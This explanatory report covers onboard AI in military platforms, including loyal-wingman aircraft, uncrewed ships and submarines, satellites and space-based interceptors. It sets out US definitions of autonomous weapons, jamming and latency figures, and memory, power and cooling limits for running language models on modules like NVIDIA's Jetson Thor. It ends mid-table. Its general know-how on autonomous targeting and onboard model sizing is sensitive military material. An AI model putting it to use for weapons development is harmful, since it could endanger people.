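# Onboard AI in autonomous weapon platforms: loyal-wingman aircraft, warships and satellites

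## What is onboard AI, and how does it differ from AI reached over a link?

Onboard AI is machine-learning software that runs on the computers of the aircraft, ship, submarine or satellite that uses it. Military writers call these vehicles platforms. A platform can also send data over a radio or satellite link to AI on a larger computer elsewhere and wait for the answer. The larger computer can hold a far more capable model, but the platform cannot use it when the link fails. Armed forces expect their enemies to jam links in wartime, so they put some models on the platform itself.

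Much of the public discussion concerns loyal wingmen, uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force's version is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, whose first two prototypes are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. The "AI" on such an aircraft is several programs, which different firms write using different methods. Most of these programs run during a single patrol.

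### One flight, several layers of software

Suppose a fighter pilot wants a wingman to patrol a stretch of sky ahead and report what it finds. The pilot picks a task rather than steering the wingman, and the order travels as a short coded message giving the area, the time, the height limits and what the aircraft may do there. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a page on the Air Force's portal for software standards, describes a test in which an operator on the ground sent commands to a YFQ-42A and the aircraft carried them out for more than four hours.

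Mission autonomy is the software that decides how to carry out the order. It plans a route, sets a speed, chooses when to switch on the radar, and sends a stream of headings and heights to the layer below, flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft stable and airworthy. Many times a second, flight autonomy compares the attitude the aircraft should have with the attitude the sensors measure, and moves the control surfaces and throttle to correct the difference. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026) makes the same distinction, and describes mission autonomy as the part that makes tactical decisions in real time, including when the datalink is lost. Bradley is a former F-16 pilot who works for Shield AI, a company that sells mission software.

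Partway through the patrol, the wingman's sensors pick up another aircraft. Perception software detects the object, classifies it (as a fighter, an airliner or a flock of birds, for example), and tracks it as the same object from one moment to the next. It outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a speed, a probable type and a confidence score. Mission autonomy software uses that list and may turn the wingman for a better look, keep its distance, or send the pilot a report. If the link is down, the software holds the report until the link returns and follows the instructions people loaded before take-off for that case.

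The Air Force has built this division into its contracts. *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of Air Force briefing slides, assigns flight autonomy to the company that builds the aircraft and mission autonomy to a separate provider, and calls for strong isolation between flight-critical and mission software. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines the interface between the two. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the service can therefore update mission software without affecting airworthiness. During a single flight, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, to Anduril's own. The switch is good evidence that the interface works, but it does not show how tactically skilled either program is.

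### What kind of software each layer uses

Onboard systems still rely on hand-written rules for much of their autonomy. A flight-control law is a set of equations, chosen by an engineer, that determines, for example, how far to move the elevator when the nose is two degrees too low. Engineers can analyse such a law on paper and find its limits before anyone flies it, which makes it the natural choice for flight autonomy. Mission autonomy uses rules too, often arranged as a tree of conditions. For example, an aircraft might return home if its fuel drops below a set level and otherwise investigate any new object that appears.

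Rules work poorly for perception because nobody can write down what a destroyer looks like from every angle, in every light and through haze. Engineers instead collect thousands of labelled images and use them to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted to fit examples. A small network is often enough because the task is narrow.

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a program to manoeuvre. The program flies many simulated engagements and receives a score for each, and the training procedure shifts it towards the actions that scored well. This produces a policy, which is a function that takes in the current situation, such as the aircraft's own speed and height and the other aircraft's position, and returns the next action. The method can find tactics that no engineer thought of, but also tricks that work only in the simulator.

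Foundation models, of which language models are the best known, are large networks trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Flying an aircraft straight and level does not require one. On a platform, they would most likely be used at the top of the stack, where one might turn a spoken order into a structured task or condense a long list of sensor reports into two sentences for a busy pilot.

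A product's name seldom shows which of these methods the product uses. Bradley calls Hivemind an "AI pilot", but that label could describe a tree of rules, a trained policy or a mixture of the two.

### Parameters, training and inference

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. It multiplies them by other numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this through many layers, and the last layer's numbers are the answer. In training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It does this over and over, sometimes for months on thousands of processors. Inference is running the finished network on new data to get an answer, with the weights fixed.

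The platform normally runs only inference. Developers train the model in a data centre, test it, and copy the weights to the aircraft or ship. An onboard model therefore does not usually learn from what the sensors pick up during a mission. Crews bring the recordings home, and developers may use them to train the next version.

The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and the range is enormous.

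| Kind of model | Typical number of parameters | What one run of the network produces |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring policy from reinforcement learning | Thousands to a few million | The next command |
| Image detector | Millions to tens of millions | Locations and labels for the objects in one image |
| Small language model | One billion to about ten billion | One word or piece of a word |
| Largest language models | Hundreds of billions to more than a trillion | One word or piece of a word |

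A large language model may thus have a hundred thousand times as many parameters as the detector in a drone's camera. It also has to run once for every fragment of text it produces, so a paragraph takes hundreds of runs. The memory and computing power this requires on an aircraft depend on the hardware, but the difference in size shown in the table is the main reason "AI on a drone" and "AI in a chatbot" usually mean very different things.

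A model's size is a poor guide to its usefulness on a narrow job, though larger models can handle a wider range of tasks. A detector with ten million parameters can search video for ships at many frames a second on a modest chip. But it will fail on anything outside the classes in its training data, and it cannot explain a surprising result or take a new instruction in words.

### From edge to cloud

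Edge computing happens on or next to the device that uses the result, while cloud computing happens in a data centre that the device reaches over a network. There are several stages between the two. Each stage further from the platform at the front has more room for computers but a longer or more fragile connection to that platform.

The nearest computers outside an uncrewed aircraft are on the crewed aircraft that commands it, perhaps tens of kilometres away. A large command aircraft can carry racks of processors and the generators to power them. The next stage out is a ship's server room, which has still more power and cooling. That room is onboard for the ship, but a radio link away for a drone the ship has launched. A field data centre, a shipping container full of servers at a forward base, can serve a whole formation of troops. The furthest stage is a commercial-scale data centre, often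 on another continent. If the traffic goes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, a question and its answer take about half a second in transit, before counting any computing time. That delay is tolerable for a weekly intelligence summary but far too long for keeping an aircraft level.

Most uncrewed systems today depend heavily on a link, though more to reach a human operator than a remote model. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this link their critical weakness because drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats need it to navigate, identify targets and fire, and most crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. The same analysis finds that narrower onboard functions, such as automatic target recognition and navigation aids, are already routine in Ukraine.

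Designs often combine the two. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, described one to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A Ukrainian pilot steers an attack drone by video link for most of its flight. If jamming breaks the link in the last kilometre, an onboard algorithm with a library of permitted targets flies the drone the rest of the way. The onboard model can be small because it performs one task and has only a few seconds to do it. A headquarters far behind the front may use much larger models to sift reports and plan the next day's flights.

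### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

A weapon's degree of autonomy is a separate matter from the software it carries. There is no agreed international definition, and the US one is the most widely quoted. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. (The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days; the wording here is that of January 2023.)

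Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Horowitz gives the example of a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target to crash into. It runs each camera image through a classifier trained on Russian tanks and strikes when it gets a match. A person chose the area and the type of target but not the individual tank, so the weapon is autonomous under the directive's wording. A missile carrying the same classifier is semi-autonomous if it homes in on a tank that an operator has marked on a screen.

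Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical hard case, in which a swarm of drones is sent against one formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted the tanks one by one.

Many people describe the same distinctions by the operator's place in a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two vocabularies:

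- With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. This is the semi-autonomous case.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system and treats it as one kind of autonomous weapon.
- With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks with nobody supervising after activation.

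The Congressional Research Service notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without any machine learning. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, has an automatic mode that uses fixed rules to identify and fire at incoming missiles. Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with deterministic software of this sort. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy drone of the 1990s, which finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably met the US definition too. Horowitz classes the older radar-homing missile as semi-autonomous because a pilot picks out a radar before firing, even though nobody can recall the missile or check what is beside the radar when it hits.

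An onboard model also need not choose targets. It may steer a ship clear of other traffic, or sort a satellite's images so that the satellite sends down only the useful ones. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. On a weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones a person has selected, time the shot and guide the missile in, and the system is still semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target.

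Often the hardware could act with more autonomy than its users allow. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The maker of Turkey's Kargu-2 also describes it as a weapon for human operators. But a 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that forces in Libya had used it without a data connection to an operator to attack retreating troops. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the maker disputes. Inspecting the drone's processor and model could not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which mode its users launched it in.

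The location of the model also does not decide whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive, because the directive's definition contains no condition about links. CSIS points to command software that could assign targets to many weapons at once from well behind the front. If such software selected a target and ordered the strike over a working connection, with no person intervening, the combination of software and drone would fit the words "select and engage" even if the drone itself carried only an autopilot. Location still matters greatly in practice. Horowitz argues that a system that works only through the cloud can hardly power an autonomous weapon, since such weapons generally have to operate without a data link, and this is persuasive for a drone built to fly through jamming.

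## Which platforms need a model on board?

Four conditions favor putting computing on the platform. The link may be jammed, blocked or deliberately silent. A decision may be due before a message can be sent and answered. The sensors may produce more data than the link can carry, and there may be too few operators for the number of platforms. Most military platforms face at least one of these conditions some of the time, but a platform that does may not need a trained model, and it seldom needs a large one.

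### Jammed, blocked and silent links

The best-known figures on jamming come from the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. Units that needed eight or nine drones to hit a target now often need only one or two. The figures are rough, and resistance to jamming accounts for only part of the gain, because onboard navigation also makes up for unskilled operators.

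Water blocks radio, so beyond about 100 metres sound is the only practical way to send data wirelessly through the sea, and it carries very little. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives typical rates of up to 100 kilobits a second within a kilometre, about 10 kilobits between 5 and 100 kilometres, and at most 1 kilobit beyond that. At 1 kilobit a second, a short text order takes a second or two to send, but a one-megabyte sonar image takes more than two hours. Sound also travels at only about 1,500 metres a second in water, according to *A Survey on Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2017), so a message sent 100 kilometres and its reply spend more than two minutes in transit. Blue-green light can carry 10 megabits a second, but only over 100 metres or so of clear water. A submarine can put up an antenna and use radio instead, but it risks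 being seen.

Crews may also choose radio silence, because an enemy can locate a transmitter by its signal. A silent aircraft can still listen for new orders, but it cannot send its camera images to a remote model for analysis.

### Decisions that cannot wait for a reply

*Objective comparison between GEO and NGSO* (Kuhn, 2026) gives 240 milliseconds for one trip through a geostationary satellite, so a question and its answer take about half a second. In that time, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 125 metres. An International Telecommunication Union table on the Digital Regulation Platform gives a higher figure for geostationary satellites, about 700 milliseconds, and about 50 milliseconds for satellites in low orbit.

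The effect of a half-second delay depends on the task. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots each fly 12 simulated close-range dogfights with different delays between moving the controls and seeing the result. A delay of a quarter of a second made no significant difference, and many pilots did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the pilots ended up in clearly worse positions, even though their simulated aircraft could outmanoeuvre the opponent. In preliminary tests at 1.5 seconds and above, pilots often flew into the ground. Thirtyacre puts the delay of satellite control links at 0.25 to 1 second each way, or 0.5 to 2 seconds in total, so such links range from awkward to unusable for a dogfight. A remote AI pilot would react faster than a person but would see the same delayed picture.

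Missile defence is the usual example of a decision that people are too slow to make. A space-based interceptor would try to hit a ballistic missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning brightly and before it releases warheads or decoys. Lockheed Martin's *Extending the Shield Upward* (2026) puts this phase at three to five minutes. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) gives 186 seconds for the Topol, a Russian solid-fuel missile, and 289 seconds for North Korea's Hwasong-15.

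Half a second of link delay is trivial on that scale, but people would have very little time to decide whether to fire. Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois, in *The "Golden Dome"*, calculates that a defence system probably could not fire at a solid-fuel missile until 45 seconds after its engines start, and would usually need another 30 seconds or more to establish that the rocket was attacking. A missile aimed at Seattle from the nearest Russian base needs to burn for only 150 seconds, which would leave the interceptor about 75 seconds to reach it. Stein and colleagues also model a system that releases its interceptor 15 seconds after launch, and note that this allows "functionally no decision time" and might lead the system to attack a peaceful space launch. Giving people more time to decide requires more interceptors, because each one can then cover less of the Earth. Lamb estimates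 that even with only 30 seconds for assessment, defending the continental United States against a single solid-fuel missile would take 4,000 interceptors in orbit.

None of this requires the interceptor to make the firing decision, since software on the ground or on another satellite could make it and send the order. But the interceptor has to steer itself on the final approach. At 4 kilometres a second, the lowest speed that Stein and colleagues consider, it travels 2 kilometres while a signal goes up to a geostationary satellite and the reply comes back. The U.S. Space Force's *Space-Based Interceptors for Boost-Phase Missile Defense in the Endo-Atmospheric Region* (2025), a request for proposals from industry, reflects this split. It seeks an intercept within 180 seconds of detection and "onboard autonomy for execution", but also radio links that can update the target's position during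 flight.

### More data than the link can carry

Suppose a satellite's sensor produces 10 gigabits of data a second throughout a 95-minute orbit, or 57,000 gigabits in total. The satellite can send down 1 gigabit a second, but only during the 10 minutes when a ground station is in view, so it can send 600 gigabits, or about 1% of the total. If the sensor ran for only a tenth of the orbit, the satellite could send down about 10% of the data.

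Satellites vary widely in how much of their data they can send to the ground. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (Sun, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 2% of captured data reached the ground. *OrbitChain* (2025) describes a much better case, a European Sentinel-2 satellite that generates about 2.7 terabytes a day and can send down 1 terabyte. Even so, some of its images wait up to 30 days, which may be acceptable for mapping farmland but is too long for finding a ship that is under way.

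One remedy is to run a detector in orbit and send down only what it finds. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* (Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero et al., 2026) describes one designed for a satellite of about 8 kilograms. Its network recognises aircraft in images and fits in the 8 megabytes of memory on a low-power chip. The satellite would transmit a few kilobytes of positions, times and confidence scores instead of gigabytes of images. The team tested the detector on the ground, and its speed in orbit, 25 to 30 images a second, is a projection. Analysts would never see an aircraft that the detector missed unless the satellite kept the original image.

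Onboard processing can also work without object recognition. Sun and colleagues built a system that compares each new image with an older one of the same place and sends only the parts that changed. It finds clouds with brightness thresholds, aligns the two images by matching landmarks, and then compares pixels, all conventional image-processing methods. In a simulation with ten ground stations, the system raised the share of data delivered on time from 30% to 88%.

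Aircraft have the same problem on a smaller scale. Baghal, a student at the US Air Force's staff college, wrote in 2016 that satellite capacity had not kept pace with the video from Predator and Reaper drones.

### Too few operators

The National Interest's *Revolutionary Leap* notes that a distant human still controls every turn, climb and change of speed of the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone. Loyal wingmen cannot be flown this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), an official in 2023 described notional plans for 1,000 of them, two for each of about 500 crewed fighters, and a fighter pilot cannot steer two more aircraft by hand while flying their own.

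Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 while fighting a much larger army. CSIS finds that autonomous features have cut operator training to between 30 minutes and a day, which eases a shortage of skilled people even where each drone still has its own operator.

A shortage of operators alone is a weak reason to put a model on the platform. Software in a data centre could direct a thousand drones if their links were good. The shortage matters most when combined with jamming, because a unit with few people cannot take over by hand when many links degrade at once.

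### Six platforms compared

The table applies the four conditions to five platforms that might carry a model and, for contrast, to a remotely piloted drone. It uses an uncrewed ship and an uncrewed submarine because a crew on board can make decisions without any link.

| Platform | Link | Time to decide | Data | Operators | Need for onboard computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal wingman | Enemy may jam it; pilot may order silence | Seconds or less in combat | Raw sensor data may overload a degraded link | One pilot for two aircraft | High, for flying, perception and tactics |
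| Surface ship | Satellite link usually works in peacetime; less reliable in war | Minutes to avoid a collision, seconds against a missile | Moderate | Nobody aboard, perhaps for months | High, for navigation and machinery |
| Submarine | Water blocks radio | Usually minutes | Sonar data far exceeds what sound can carry | Nobody aboard | Very high |
| Sensing satellite | Ground station in view for minutes per pass | Hours for mapping, seconds for missile warning | About 1% gets down in the example above | Few people for many satellites | High, for sorting and compressing data |
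| Space-based interceptor | Short updates by radio | Under a minute to fire, fractions of a second to steer | Small once it is homing | Few people for thousands of interceptors | Essential for homing |
| Remotely piloted drone | Has to work for most of the flight | A delay of a second is usually tolerable | Video strains the satellite link | A crew controls each aircraft | Low while the link holds |

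Submarines have the clearest need because seawater absorbs radio waves, and no investment in satellites or radios will change that. The need is less obvious for surface ships. *NOMARS At-sea Demo* (2025) describes the *Defiant*, a 180-foot ship that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built to spend up to a year at sea with nobody on board. DARPA calls reliability without a maintenance crew "the new hardest problem". Much of the useful software on such a ship may therefore monitor pumps and engines for signs of failure rather than look for enemies.

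Remotely piloted drones also use some automation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that the Reaper's autopilot can now take off and land by itself, although the Air Force still requires a human crew for safety. Long-established autopilot functions like this need onboard computing but no large model.

### Needing a model and needing a large one

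Most of the needs in the table are narrow. Small networks, or guidance equations with no learning at all, can do the following work:

- Perception: detecting and tracking objects in images, radar returns or sonar.
- Navigation: holding a route, avoiding obstacles, and estimating position when satellite navigation fails, for example by matching the ground below to a stored map.
- Homing: steering towards a target that a person or another system has already chosen.

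Current practice supports this. CSIS finds that Ukrainian firms prefer to train small models on small datasets, because these run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. Such software now recognises targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. For space-based interceptors, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Space Force advances proliferated LEO missile defense architecture under SBI program* mentions machine learning for combining sensor data, managing tracks and ranking engagements, all well-defined numerical tasks. U.S. Space Force's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)*, a call for research on satellites that can work with poor links, asks for methods that would halve the time from detecting a threat to acting on it and cut operators' workload by a quarter, but does not specify a language model for either.

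Proposals for large models concern less structured work. Besides turning spoken orders into tasks, a language model might rewrite the plan when no rule covers the situation, such as when a target has moved, an ally is in the way and fuel is low all at once. It might also describe an unfamiliar object in words for a human, where a detector would return only a low confidence score. Whether large models can do this reliably enough for a weapon is a separate question from whether the work has to happen on the platform.

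### Better links and programmed behaviour

There is a good case for keeping large models off the platform altogether, because links are improving. General Atomics' *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* describes flights of an MQ-9 controlled through satellites in low orbit. The company says the link cut the delay significantly and can serve every phase of flight. The test manager quoted in Defense Advancement's *MQ-9 Reaper Drone Tested with Upgraded SATCOM* said that delay fell tenfold and bandwidth more than doubled. A delay of 50 milliseconds, which is typical of low orbit, would be well within what the pilots in Thirtyacre's simulator could tolerate. Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a cable. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, the analyst Kateryna Bondar discusses one that carries 40 to 50 kilometres of cable and has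 a better connection than radio provides.

When a link fails in a way that planners foresaw, a platform can follow programmed instructions to continue its route, circle and wait, or go home. The decision to fire, the most consequential one, may not need onboard judgement either. Speakers on a panel reported in Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* said that a loyal wingman's software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but that operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the release of weapons. An aircraft under that rule can hold its fire when it loses contact.

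These arguments are weaker against small onboard models. A faster link with more capacity is not necessarily harder to jam, and jets and satellites cannot use a cable. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) notes that relay satellites can lengthen a satellite's contact with the ground, but clouds can interrupt the laser links that would carry much more data. None of these links helps a submarine while it is submerged.

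The case against large onboard models is much stronger. A platform needs one only if it is out of contact, faces a situation that nobody planned for, and cannot wait. An uncrewed submarine may be out of contact for weeks, but it can often come up and ask for instructions. A sensing satellite can usually hold a puzzling image until it reaches its next ground station. An interceptor cannot wait, but it has only one job to do. A loyal wingman cut off in the middle of an air battle comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Even then, it could abandon the mission and fly home. But if jamming cut the link on most flights, an aircraft that went home every time would be of little use.

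## How large a model can a platform carry?

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a current computer module for robots, is smaller than a paperback book. It can hold a language model with 100 billion parameters, but runs it at only about five tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. A 10-billion-parameter model runs about ten times as fast, and a trillion-parameter model does not fit. These figures come from two formulas, one for memory and one for speed. Power, cooling, vibration and space determine whether a platform can carry a bigger computer.

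### Memory to hold the weights

A computer has to keep a model's weights in its working memory while the model runs. The space they take up is:

bytes needed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Language models usually come out of training with 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters takes 20 gigabytes. Engineers can reduce the precision to 4 bits per parameter, which shrinks the same model to 5 gigabytes. At 4 bits, 100 billion parameters take 50 gigabytes and a trillion take 500. An image detector with 10 million parameters takes only 20 megabytes even at 16 bits, so perception software fits on almost any platform.

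The T5000, the larger of NVIDIA's Thor modules, has 128 gigabytes of memory, according to the data sheet (NVIDIA, 2026). In theory, that can hold 256 billion parameters at 4 bits each. But the operating system, the camera images and every other program share the same memory, so a realistic maximum is perhaps 200 billion.

A language model also needs memory for the text it is processing. It keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token to avoid computing them again, and the cache grows with the text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open-weight language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, puts the cache of its 7-billion-parameter model at 144 kilobytes per token. The cache for a 30,000-token mission log would take up more than 4 gigabytes. At the model's limit of about half a million tokens, the cache is more than four times the size of the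 weights, even when the weights are stored at 16 bits.

### Memory bandwidth

To produce one token, an ordinary "dense" model uses nearly all of its weights, so the processor has to read them from memory each time. For a single stream of text, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. That sets a speed limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Thor's memory bandwidth is 273 gigabytes a second. Dividing that by model size gives about 55 tokens a second for the 10-billion-parameter model (5 gigabytes) and about 5 for the 100-billion-parameter model (50 gigabytes). The table shows the same calculation for two older Jetsons, using figures from NVIDIA's comparison of its developer kits, and for the H200, an NVIDIA data-centre accelerator. All the speeds are calculated upper limits for dense models at 4 bits per parameter.

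| Computer | Memory | Bandwidth | 10 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 20 tokens/s | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 41 tokens/s | 4 tokens/s | Does not fit |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 55 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s | Does not fit |
| One H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 960 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s | Does not fit |

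The H200 has hardly more memory than Thor, so it cannot hold a much larger model, but it runs models faster because it has nearly 18 times the bandwidth. A trillion-parameter model needs at least four H200s, and a typical server has eight. If the eight chips could divide the work perfectly, they would produce up to 77 tokens a second.

A small computer can store a large model's weights on a solid-state drive, but reading them from there is too slow. Thor can read from a drive at roughly 16 gigabytes a second, so a dense trillion-parameter model would take about half a minute to generate each token.

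Real speeds are lower than these limits. The tests in *K2-Horizon* imply about 185 tokens a second for the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on an H200, roughly 60% of the maximum calculated from the formula.

Developers can also generate more than one token per pass through the weights. A single pass can serve several requests at once. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, reports 151 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model on Thor with up to eight simultaneous requests, whereas the ceiling for a single stream would be about 68 at 4 bits. Speculative decoding uses a quick add-on or a smaller model to predict the next few tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. In *K2-Horizon*, this made the 7-billion-parameter model 2.2 times as fast for a single request.

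### Models that read only part of their weights

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters but reads less than 7% of its weights per token.

Two mid-sized models from the same family, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, each take 70 to 75 gigabytes at 16 bits and would fit on Thor. The dense model has 32 billion parameters. The processor must read 67 gigabytes per token to run it, so it could generate 4 tokens a second. The mixture-of-experts model has 36 billion parameters but requires reading only 11 gigabytes per token, so it could generate about 26 tokens a second, and its test scores are nearly the same. Maheshwari measured a smaller gain on Thor with a similar pair from the Qwen3 family, 226 tokens a second for the mixture-of-experts model against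 79 for the dense one. Those tests ran up to eight requests at once, and different requests use different experts, so the processor has to read more of the weights.

This design saves reading time but not memory. Even the 4-bit version of K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model, takes up 230 gigabytes, far more than Thor has. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion for each token would suit Thor better. It would take up 50 gigabytes and run at up to 55 tokens a second.

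### What these speeds allow

A 50-token report to a pilot takes about one second at 55 tokens per second and nine seconds at 5.5. But many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, the same report would take 37 seconds at the higher speed and six minutes at the lower one. That delay is often acceptable on an uncrewed submarine but too long for a wingman in a dogfight.

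A model processes input text much faster than it generates output, because the processor can work on many input tokens at once. A dense 100-billion-parameter model needs about 400 trillion operations to process a 2,000-token situation report. Thor's peak is about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, so it could process the report in under half a second at best. A large onboard model is therefore better suited to reading long inputs and giving short answers, such as a choice among five prepared plans, than to writing at length.

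### Electrical power

NVIDIA rates the T5000 at a maximum of 130 watts and lists lower settings of 70, 90 and 120 watts, while Maheshwari gives a range of 40 to 130 watts. The smaller T4000 draws at most 90 watts. It has half the memory but the same bandwidth, so it can also generate at most 55 tokens a second with a 10-billion-parameter model. One H200 draws up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts.

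As a rough estimate, a fighter-sized drone can generate between ten and several tens of kilowatts, and its radar, radios and flight controls need most of that. A Thor module would use very little power by comparison, but an eight-chip server could take a third or more of the drone's output. Ships generate from hundreds of kilowatts to several megawatts, depending on size, so a large warship could run the same server on less than 1% of its supply.

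Battery-powered platforms have much less energy to spare. A small drone with a 100-watt-hour battery could power a Thor at full load for about 46 minutes with its motors off. Running one at full load for 30 days on an uncrewed submarine would use 94 kilowatt-hours, about as much as the battery of a large electric car holds. It would make more sense to keep the large model off until a smaller one detected something unusual.

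### Cooling

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. If the coolant is allowed to warm by 10°C, removing 10 kilowatts of heat takes about a quarter of a litre of seawater a second, roughly the flow of a garden hose. Air cooling takes about 0.8 cubic metres a second at sea level and more than 3 cubic metres a second at an altitude of 12 kilometres, where air is only a quarter as dense.

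Outside air also cools a fast aircraft less well than its temperature suggests, because the air heats up as the inlet brings it to rest. The temperature rise equals the square of the aircraft's speed divided by twice the air's heat capacity, or about 31°C at 250 metres a second. On a 40°C day at low altitude, the cooling air would therefore arrive at 71°C. That is only 9°C below the 80°C maximum that NVIDIA allows at the metal plate that draws heat from the T5000. Aircraft can also pass heat into their fuel, but the fuel can absorb less as the tank empties.

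Cooling the computers is much easier on a ship, where pumps can supply seawater for as long as the generators run. A submarine has the same cold water but less electricity. Satellites have different limits because they can only radiate their heat away.

### Vibration and space

The T5000 measures 87 by 100 by 15 millimetres and weighs 350 grams. The developer kit, which adds a circuit board, connectors and a cooler, takes up nearly 12 times the volume.

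NVIDIA tested the modules largely against standards for road vehicles. They operated through shocks of 50 times the force of gravity and an hour of random vibration along each axis. The altitude tests went up to 16,000 feet with the modules running and 40,000 feet with them switched off. Many military jets fly higher than 16,000 feet, so an aircraft builder would have to test the module further or enclose it in a sealed, cooled box. NVIDIA also states in the data sheet that its products are not designed, authorised or warranted for military, aircraft or space equipment, and that customers who install them there do so at their own risk.

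By a rough estimate, these limits allow a small drone to carry a model of up to about 10 billion parameters, and a fighter-sized drone to carry one of up to 100 or 200 billion on a single module. The larger drone could carry a few more modules in place of some fuel or payload. A large warship could carry a trillion-parameter model in an ordinary server rack if the rack were protected from shock and salt air.

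### Quantisation: fewer bits per weight

All the 4-bit figures above depend on quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values. The software therefore divides the weights into small groups, gives each group a scale factor that suits its largest weight, and rounds every weight to the nearest value on that scale. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, 16 weights share one 8-bit scale factor, so each weight takes up about 4.5 bits. A 10-billion-parameter model then needs 5.6 gigabytes instead of 5, and its maximum speed on Thor drops from 55 tokens a second to 49.

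Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, and small models lose the most. The table gives average scores from *K2-Horizon* on seven tests of mathematics, programming, science, reasoning and following instructions.

| K2-Horizon model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Change from 16 to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 58.8% | 57.9% | 53.5% | −5.3 points |
| 3.7 billion | 73.2% | 71.4% | 66.3% | −6.9 points |
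| 7 billion | 79.4% | 79.7% | 77.3% | −2.1 points |
| 32 billion | 84.7% | 85.5% | 85.4% | +0.7 points |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 85.3% | 85.6% | 85.6% | +0.3 points |

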